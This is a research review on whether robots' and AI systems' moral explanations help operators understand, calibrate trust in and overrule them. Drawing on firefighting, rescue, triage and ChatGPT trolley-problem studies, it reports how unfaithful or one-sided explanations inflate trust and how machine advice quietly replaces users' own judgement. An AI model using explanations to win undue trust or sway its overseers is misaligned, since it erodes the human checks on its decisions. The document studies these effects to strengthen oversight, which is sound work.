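Teams tended to perform better when people knew more about the robot. During shared work, each additional percentage point of correct answers about the robot was associated with a 0.27-point increase in the team's performance score, which combined speed, accuracy and the share of victims rescued. However, the robot's way of communicating had no detectable effect on performance. If knowledge improves performance, the 15-point difference in correct answers between the explainable and silent robots would raise the score by about 4 points, which would be easy to miss in groups of this size. But the association might also exist simply because attentive people both answer more questions correctly and work better.

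Explanations did change how people divided the work. Participants were more likely to let the robot rescue a victim they had found themselves when it explained its actions than when it was silent. Verhagen suggests they held back when the robot explained that it was on its way to pick someone up. This is a practical form of understanding, because a person who knows what the robot intends can do something else. But when the robot faces a moral choice, the same tendency could lead operators to leave it a decision they ought to make. The experiment cannot distinguish good coordination from overreliance, because RescueBot never made a decision that someone should have stopped.

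### What could reconcile the findings

Time pressure is a plausible reason why the health professionals ignored explanations, but it cannot be the only one, because full explanations did not measurably help Winikoff's readers, who had no deadline. RescueBot's partners did have a deadline, and the explanations did not noticeably increase their workload. RescueBot sent one-line messages, whereas the triage agent presented text that people had to stop and read, so time pressure probably does most harm when explanations are long.

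Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones and did somewhat better, but people preferred the full version when the short one left out the fact they wanted. An explanation therefore has to answer the operator's question as well as being short.

Professionals called the explanations useful afterwards but hardly read them during the task, and timing may be the reason. An explanation given before a decision can still change what the operator does, while one given afterwards can help her only with later decisions. Verhagen has since designed a firefighting robot system called TEAMS that proposes and explains its next destination as it drives there, so the operator can read the explanation when she would otherwise be waiting.

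Some results look better than they are because the studies measured how people felt rather than how they performed. Kasenberg and colleagues found a large effect, but they used ratings and compared against poor explanations. The 2025 firefighting experiment tested people's understanding of the robots and found that it was often the weakest part of their control, whichever explanation they had seen. But the choice of measure doesn't explain every result either, because knowledge and felt understanding followed much the same pattern with RescueBot.

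Another possibility is that explanations help when they tell people something new. This fits the results better than the other four. Winikoff's scenarios already contained most of the reasons. Participants read that the robot had no mixer, and then that it mixed by hand for that reason. People with the silent RescueBot had no such description and often couldn't tell what it was doing. The health professionals could already see each patient's symptoms and had chosen the priorities themselves, but they missed having the survival chances, which they could not calculate in their heads. The shopping robot's real answers also contained information that the vague sentences lacked. Nobody has tested this idea directly, for instance by giving the same explanation to people who can and cannot see the facts it mentions.

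If it is right, a moral alert should focus on what the operator cannot see. In the burning office, she may already see the smoke and the exit on her screen, so she would learn little from a list of these facts. She is less likely to know that the robot would switch to fighting the fire if the exit were blocked, or that it has not taken the child in the next room into account.

To find out whether explanations improve understanding, researchers would need operators to supervise a system through a series of moral choices under time pressure, some of which the system gets wrong. They would ask the operators to predict the system's decisions and record which decisions the operators take over. One group would receive the system's reasons, another only status reports, and a third nothing. The status-report group is essential because RescueBot's partners learned a good deal about the robot from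 messages that contained no reasons.

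## Whether explanations improve trust

Designers often expect explanations to make people trust a system more. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on users' trust, calls this assumption the *explainability-trust hypothesis*, a term from Kästner and colleagues. The survey points out that explanations can also show people when a system is wrong, and an explanation that does this well lowers their trust.

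An explanation can harm an operator's work by increasing trust in a system that is not trustworthy. For *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people online to judge six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each of five facts, such as the applicant's final grade, contributed to the score.

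The charts for the low scores contained clear signs of the error. In one, the final grade and English skills counted against an applicant whose CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers intended participants to compare the chart with the CV and notice the error. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw only the scores. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. People who saw the charts also felt that they understood the algorithm better, so a manager with such a chart might feel well informed while underrating a good applicant.

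Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs, so it has to fall as readily as it rises and vary with the kind of decision. Suppose fire officers review a robot's decisions and agree with 90% of them when the source of the fire was known, but only 60% when it was unknown. If the source is known in two thirds of fires, they agree with 80% overall. An operator who trusted the robot equally in every fire could match this average, but she would trust it too little when the source is known and too much when it is not. An explanation helps to calibrate her trust if it helps her tell these situations apart.

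Moral trust also depends on which norms the robot follows and how it ranks them. An operator who cannot accept the ranking should have little moral trust in the robot, no matter how reliably the robot applies it.

### Justifying a disputed choice

When norms conflict, a robot has to break one of them, and some people will disapprove whatever it does. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on whether a robot can limit the loss of trust by giving its reasons. The experiments, with a total of 3,596 participants, compared justifications with plain explanations, which named no norm or value.

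Justifications reduced people's moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than plain explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but still appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions. Similarly, a fire officer may think a colleague made the wrong call and still respect him for having considered the right things.

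Chance is an unlikely explanation, because there were so many participants and more than one experiment had the same result. But large samples can also make small effects statistically significant. With two groups of 600 people, for example, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations would be enough.

Perceived trustworthiness may also recover when it should not, which is a larger problem for operators. Suppose the firefighting robot puts out the fire before it helps the man in office 7, and cites a brigade rule. If an operator thinks the robot should have rescued him first, she learns from this explanation that it will probably make the same choice in the next similar fire. She then has good reason to trust the robot to be consistent but equally good reason to take that decision away from it. A general rating of trustworthiness combines her confidence in its consistency with her objection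 to its choice.

An unfaithful justification might also restore as much trust as a faithful one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites some evidence for this from language models. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, users who saw a model's answers one at a time gave the same trust ratings whether the explanations were faithful or unfaithful.

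### Errors and deliberate risks

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found a less encouraging result for robots that knowingly put someone in danger. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, each went on two simulated military missions in a virtual landscape, following a partner whose job was to detect explosives and lead the way. Half followed a human soldier and half a four-legged robot, though an experimenter in the next room controlled both.

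In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one, the partner then admitted that it had given bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route "because we had to keep moving". Both times it acknowledged that it had put the participant in danger.

Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles). The table shows their average ratings.

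| Account and dimension | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Of the three ratings, the explosion damaged perceived ability most. When the partner blamed its sensor, all three ratings recovered, and benevolence and integrity nearly returned to their starting levels. When it said it had chosen speed, perceived ability recovered somewhat, integrity did not reliably change, and benevolence fell further. Kox and colleagues found no difference in how people judged the robot and human partners, though they had expected one.

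Trust in the partner's ability regained less than half of what it had lost under either account. It is unclear whether the accounts caused that recovery, because every participant received one. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, an experiment on repairing trust in robots, includes the missing comparison, with silence as one of its five responses to a violation. After the explosion, the mission continued and the partner gave another instruction before the final questionnaire. A minute or two without another explosion might have restored some confidence by itself, but time alone cannot explain why trust in the partner's benevolence rose after one account and fell after the other.

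The wording may explain part of that difference. The partner with the weak sensor said that it had failed, which Kox and colleagues think may have turned its explanation into an apology. The partner in a hurry defended its choice, and participants might have been more forgiving if it had called the quick route a mistake.

#### Which account led to better-calibrated trust

Participants rated their partner's ability more highly after hearing that its sensor had been too weak to detect an explosive. The explanation gave them little reason to do so, since the same sensor may well miss the next one. In their written answers, some participants distinguished the partner from its sensor. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." This distinction may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't reduce the risk to someone who has to walk behind the robot.

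By contrast, the partner that chose speed revealed that it would accept a risk to the participant to save time, so it was sensible to rate it lower for benevolence. The explanation that repaired trust less may therefore have calibrated it better. Kox and colleagues write that calibrated trust is the goal and that a loss of trust can be a useful adaptation.

This is only an interpretation, because the experiment did not measure how reliable the partner was. One explosion may have made participants too pessimistic about the partner's ability, in which case some recovery in their ratings was justified.

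### Whether the two results conflict

In the justification experiments, robots regained trust by naming the value behind a disputed act. In the simulated missions, the partner gave its reason for a disputed act and lost trust. These results are compatible because the experiments compared justifications with plain explanations, while the missions compared deliberate choices with errors. For example, a robot that deliberately endangers someone might get a trust rating of 2.5 with a plain explanation and 3.0 with a justification, while a robot that endangers someone by mistake gets 3.8. The justification would then help, but the deliberate choice would still be harder to forgive than the error.

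The content of the reason probably matters too. "We had to keep moving" refers to a goal but hardly justifies the choice, because it does not explain why moving on was worth the danger. The researchers had told participants to search thoroughly as well as quickly, and nobody's life depended on finishing early. If the partner had said that wounded soldiers were waiting at the end of the route, participants might still have resented the risk, but they would have had less reason to think the partner did not care about people's safety.

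Another difference is that participants in the missions were themselves in danger, whereas those in the justification experiments judged as observers. People may find it easier to respect a value when someone else bears the risk of acting on it. An operator at a screen is usually closer to the observer, so the more favourable result from the justification experiments may apply better to her. Firefighters whom a robot sends into a burning building are closer to the students in the missions.

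Participants learned halfway through the mission that their safety was not the partner's first priority. Kox and colleagues suspect that this late disclosure is one reason perceived integrity did not recover, and they expect people to react less strongly if they know the priorities beforehand. They have not tested this, but an earlier study by Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt found a similar effect for an agent's performance. People generally trusted an agent more, and lost less trust after bad advice, when it stated how certain its advice was (for instance, 80%).

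Researchers could separate these influences by having a robot make the same risky choice while some participants are in danger and others watch. The robot would give no account of its choice, explain it plainly, or justify it by citing either a minor goal or saving lives. Researchers could also let participants refuse the robot's next instruction, which the students in the simulation could not do. Those students liked the partner less when it had chosen speed, but were not reliably less willing to take it on another mission.

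Trust ratings alone do not show what people would do in such a test. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which people's decisions to delegate tasks to a robot depended on how they judged its ability and intentions, not just on overall trust. An operator who thinks a robot is competent but indifferent to her safety might let it carry equipment but not choose the route. In the laboratory study reported in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that integrity violations reduced moral trust more, while competence failures affected trust in the robot's performance. Averaging the two kinds of trust into one score would hide this difference.

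### Reasons that people do not believe

A reason that is acceptable from a person can sound absurd from a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked Americans to imagine that a stranger offers them a cookie during a walk. The stranger was either a person or a small humanoid robot, and explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. In half of the versions, the stranger also offered two dollars to anyone who ate one.

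The 292 people in the final sample rated how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. The average rating was 5.45 out of 7 when the stranger was a person and 2.75 when it was a robot. People who found the story less plausible trusted the stranger less, were less willing to eat the cookie, and suspected more *phantom costs*, the hidden motives or risks people imagine behind an offer. Lebrun and colleagues had expected implausibility to reduce moral trust more than trust in the stranger's competence, but it was related to both about equally.

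This suggests that an implausible reason lowers trust in a robot, but does not prove it. Every participant who met the robot read the same story, and the researchers measured how plausible people found it instead of varying its plausibility. Someone who dislikes robots might both distrust this one and find its story implausible. Participants also rated the story after deciding whether to eat the cookie, so some may have rated it lower to justify refusing. Nobody rated their trust before the offer, so the results do not show how much trust the robot lost. Lebrun and colleagues recommend an experiment in which robots give explanations that vary in plausibility.

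If the effect is real, a rescue robot should not tell its operator that it "could not bear" to leave a man behind, because that would give her reason to doubt the rest of the message. But designers would be wrong to choose whichever reasons sound most plausible. If a triage assistant ranked patients by the order of their files, a truthful explanation would sound absurd, and the doctor would be right to distrust the assistant.

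### Whether trust follows reliability

In most experiments on the moral reasons robots give, people rate a described or simulated robot, often after a single encounter. The trust ratings that Kasenberg and colleagues collected for their shopping robot are typical. If every participant meets an equally reliable robot, researchers can tell from the ratings whether an explanation raised trust, but not whether it led people to trust reliable robots more than unreliable ones.

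Research on AI advice has gone further by mixing good and bad advice and recording which advice people accept. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. When the suggestion differed from their own choice, they switched in 48% of cases if the AI was right and in 34% if it was wrong. This gap of 14 percentage points indicates how well they distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. An explanation that raised both figures by 10 percentage points would increase trust without changing the gap.

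Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in this way. They showed participants eight answers by a language model to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. They recruited people who knew the basics of these subjects but could rarely solve the problems themselves, so they would have to depend on the explanations. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often participants accepted right and wrong answers.

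| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

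A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Arguments on both sides increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as calibrated trust requires. A moral alert that followed this approach would give the best reason against the robot's plan along with the reason for it.

However, the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who saw the full reasoning did just as well overall, and those who saw no explanation did worst. Each group had only 25 people and made about 200 judgements, so chance could easily account for these differences. The study also used exam questions, which have agreed answers, unlike many moral choices.

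Reviews of many experiments don't settle the question either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Interventions improved such reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. In a meta-analysis of experiments with 7,706 participants in total, adding explanations to an AI's advice improved people's performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

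Even a large meta-analysis of trust ratings would not show whether the system deserved people's trust if the original studies did not record that.

#### Learning from results

People could in principle learn from experience how much to trust a system, without any explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn this over repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants relied more on good advice than on bad advice only when the experimenters told them the true answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

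An operator seldom gets such feedback on moral choices. She may learn that the man in office 7 survived, but not what would have happened if the robot had fought the fire first. Her colleagues may also disagree about which choice was right. As a substitute, a fire brigade could ask experienced officers to review the robot's decisions after each mission, then tell her how often they agreed with it in each kind of fire. This would calibrate her trust to the officers' judgement, which can also be wrong, but it would be better than having her judge the robot by how convincing it sounds.

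The same reviews would allow a proper test of explanations. Operators would work through simulated fires with one of two robots. One robot would act on the priorities it reports, and the other would report the same priorities but often break them. Only half of the operators working with each robot would see its reasons. If seeing the reasons raised trust in both robots equally, the reasons would be persuading operators without informing them. If it widened the gap in trust between the two robots, the reasons would be helping operators calibrate their trust.

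In the firefighting simulation, the type of explanation affected how often people took decisions back from the robot but had no detectable effect on trust. Researchers would therefore have to record what operators do as well as how they rate the robot.

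## How a system's moral reasons sway the operator's own judgement

An operator may come to share a robot's view of what is right without trusting the robot any more than before. Suppose the firefighting robot reports that it will put out the fire before helping the man in office 7, because the fire could reach the stairwell. The operator had thought the robot should help the man first, but now she agrees with its choice. The message may have *informed* her judgement by pointing out a danger she had overlooked, or it may have *replaced* her judgement, so that she would have agreed just as readily if the robot had recommended the opposite.

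The operator is there partly to catch the robot's mistakes, so it matters if the robot's messages sway her judgement. Suppose she would reject 8 out of 10 bad plans on her own. If the messages persuade her to accept half of those 8, she rejects only 4, although she is still responsible for the result.

Her agreement alone doesn't show which of the two has happened. To find out, researchers have to vary what she sees:

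| What the researchers change | If the message informs her | If the message replaces her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| They keep the recommendation but leave out the reason | She follows it less often | She follows it about as often |
| They give a reason that her own screen contradicts | She rejects the recommendation | She still follows it |
| They later give her a similar choice without advice | She considers the same danger again | She judges as she did before the advice |

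They also need a group that receives no advice, to see what people decide by themselves.

### Three months with a robot assistant

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The assistant helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. For 41 cadets it was a humanoid robot, and for 21 it was a person. Afterwards, the cadets read about an imaginary war and chose one of five options:

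| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Each cadet chose three times, first without advice. They then read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and chose again. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and they chose once more.

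After being advised to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The rate was almost the same when the adviser was the robot (20 of 41) as when it was the human (10 of 21). After the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 (53%) returned to their original answer.

Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 cadets' change as lasting. But only one cadet in the whole study ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 had moved past their original answer in the direction of the latest advice. The study ended there, so nobody knows whether they kept that view. Another six cadets did not move when the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, but did when it recommended protecting civilians.

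#### What the cadets' changes of mind show

Because every cadet received advice, the study cannot show how many would have changed their answer just because someone asked them again. Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to change. In the last round, all 34 cadets who changed their answer moved towards protecting civilians, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the typical cadet had favoured civilians from the start, and the two recommendations always came in the same order, so the cadets may have been following the latest advice or returning to their own view. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order.

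It is also unclear whether the advice informed the cadets' judgement or replaced it. The options already listed the number of deaths, so the recommendations contained no new facts, but they could still have drawn attention to a value. The cadets' written reasons changed along with the advice. The number who mentioned minimising deaths or completing the mission fell from 29 to 17, while the number who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 20 to 35. The cadets may have reconsidered what mattered, or they may have looked for reasons to support the assistant's suggested answer. Very few wrote that they were just following the assistant, which Tossell and colleagues take as evidence against unthinking obedience, but people may not notice how much advice affects them.

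The paper concludes that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as humans. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by roughly 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers planned to test whether the two effects were equivalent but did not report the results. The study also had no group with an unfamiliar assistant, so the three months of teamwork may have made no difference. One cadet with a human assistant could not remember who it was.

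The study's main limitation for operators is that the assistant gave recommendations but did not explain any act of its own, and the cadets were not deciding whether to overrule it. The study shows that a machine's moral recommendation may sway the people who work with it, but not that its explanations would. An explanation given before the robot acts might have a similar influence, because "extinguishing first to protect the stairwell" also suggests that the operator can let the decision stand. But she might instead treat the explanation as a claim to check.

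### Whether it helps to know that the advice comes from a machine

Some cadets were suspicious of the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." If most operators felt this way, designers could limit a system's influence by making clear that a machine wrote the message.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that telling people their advice comes from a chatbot hardly reduces its influence. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave each of their American participants one of these answers and asked them to judge either the lever or the bridge version of the trolley problem. Some participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others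 that it came from a moral advisor.

Participants' judgements followed the advice in both dilemmas, whichever source they were told it came from. In the bridge dilemma, the majority's verdict depended on the advice. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no statistically significant difference, although the bridge result came close (*p* = 0.054), so the label may have slightly weakened the advice's influence there.

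Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without advice, 80% said yes. But the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. So when an operator says she made up her own mind, that is weak evidence that she did.

The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the advisor and the advice. People may remember advice better when they agree with it, in which case excluding the other participants would exaggerate the advice's influence.

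Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice either. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, asked a separate sample of 111 Japanese adults to judge the dilemmas without advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of pulling the lever and 22.5% approved of pushing someone off the bridge. Advice changed people's judgements about the lever, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or an expert, but had no detectable effect on their judgements about the bridge. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence, but this would not explain why advice was so effective on the bridge dilemma in the American experiment. The two experiments had different participants and worded the advice differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

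The content of the advice matters too. In a dissertation, Wolff reports that advice to respect moral rules reliably influenced people across nine dilemmas, while advice to maximise welfare had little effect. Again, it made no meaningful difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

Labelling a message as machine-made is clearly not enough to keep an operator's judgement independent. But Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) went too far when they called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" in their seminar slides, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*. Half of the cadets kept their answer when their assistant first advised them to change it.

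According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, a later trolley experiment by the same researchers found that advice without an argument influenced people about as much as advice with one. If the summary is accurate, most of the influence came from the recommendation itself, which suggests that it replaced people's own judgement. People who face a painful choice may welcome anything that settles it. If so, leaving out the reasons would not protect an operator from undue influence.

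### What a robot's question implies

A robot can influence moral judgement without recommending anything. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), 58 people watched videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. They learned that one of the laboratory's two computers had been running an experiment all night, and most thought it would be wrong for the robot to knock one over. Half then saw a person tell the robot to knock over "the computer" and the robot ask whether to knock over the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer.

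People who had seen the question about knocking one over found this more acceptable than they had before. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's. They also became more likely to think the robot would find it acceptable.

Jackson and Williams explain this by an ordinary rule of conversation, that people ask only for information they need. A robot that asks which computer to knock over therefore seems willing to knock over at least one. If it later refuses to touch the left one, it has still not ruled out the right one. Robots asked such questions because their software requested clarification as soon as it detected an ambiguity, before checking whether the order was permissible.

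The researchers acknowledge that the person's calm request, rather than the robot's question, might have caused the change. A later experiment makes it less likely that the request alone explains it. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people a video in which someone asks a robot to steal "the cash box" from an office with two cash boxes. In one version the robot asked which one, and in the other it said that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden. Viewers who saw the question rated the theft as more permissible than those who saw the refusal, even though the request was the same in both videos. The data were about 19 times more likely if the predicted difference exists than if it doesn't. But the researchers did not collect ratings before the video, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing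 or the refusal may have strengthened it.

The robot that refused was using a new method. It simulates every possible meaning of an order and checks whether each is permissible and feasible. What it says depends on how many meanings pass:

- **None:** it explains why it cannot carry out any of them.
- **One:** it says that it assumes the person meant this one, and begins.
- **Several:** it asks the person to choose, but mentions only those that passed.

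Suppose the operator tells the firefighting robot to close "the fire door". There are two, and people are trapped behind the west one. Asking "East or west?" would suggest that either is fine. With the new method, the robot could reply, "Closing the east door. The west door must stay open because people are behind it." The operator, who may not have known about the people, can then object if she meant something else. Jackson and Williams note that the robot should ask for confirmation before it acts if a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

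The method works less well for real dilemmas, in which every option may break a rule. While the fire kept burning, the robot would explain why it could take none of the options. A moral alert has to help the operator choose anyway, without implying that the options are harmless or that there are no others. The question "Leave the person in office 7 or office 9?" implies both. A better message would be "The robot can reach only one person in time. Whoever waits may die. Choose office 7 or 9, or send another team."

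How a robot words a refusal may also matter. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, compared four wordings with 120 participants. When a student asked for an exam answer, the robot either just refused or added a reason based on the situation (the student is taking an exam), on its role (a good teacher does not give students answers) or on both. Which wording worked best depended on how participants understood the people and relationships involved. The researchers measured trust, confidence in understanding and perceived intelligence, so the results do not show which wording best preserves people's own moral judgement.

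### Showing competing values side by side

Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems show competing values at the same time. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots should ideally give arguments on both sides, although they doubt that chatbots would always recognise a moral dilemma. Showing both sides together could plausibly help because the cadets read about one value at a time and mostly moved towards whichever came last, and neither value comes last when both appear at once.

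But neither team tested this, and it seems nobody has tested it directly with operators who face moral choices. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, two-sided arguments helped people judge a language model's exam answers, but the exam questions had correct answers. In the firefighting simulation, people took back more decisions after seeing the likely consequences of both options, but nobody compared this with showing the consequences of only one.

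A side-by-side display can still steer the operator, because someone has to decide which values to include and what to call them. If the choice in office 7 appears as "save the man" against "follow procedure", most people will probably choose the man, but many will hesitate if "follow procedure" is replaced with "protect the people upstairs", even though the robot's options are the same. A display with two values may also leave out a third, such as the safety of the firefighters who would have to go in.

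Giving options equal space can also make a wrongful one look respectable, as the robot's question about the cash boxes did. It would be absurd for a display to give the thief's wish for a bonus as much space as the owner's property rights. The system should therefore first remove clearly impermissible options and tell the operator why, then compare those that remain. Because the system's own rules determine what it removes, the operator also needs a way to see the removed options.

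Finally, a neutral list of values doesn't tell the operator what the robot is about to do. If there is time, the robot could show her the values first and reveal its recommendation only after she has made an initial choice. That choice would then be her own, and a record of her choices before and after seeing the recommendation would show how often she changes her mind to match the robot. In an emergency, she needs the plan immediately, so the alert could state it along with what it protects and what it puts at risk: "Extinguishing first to keep the stairs usable for the people upstairs. The man in office 7 may be trapped."
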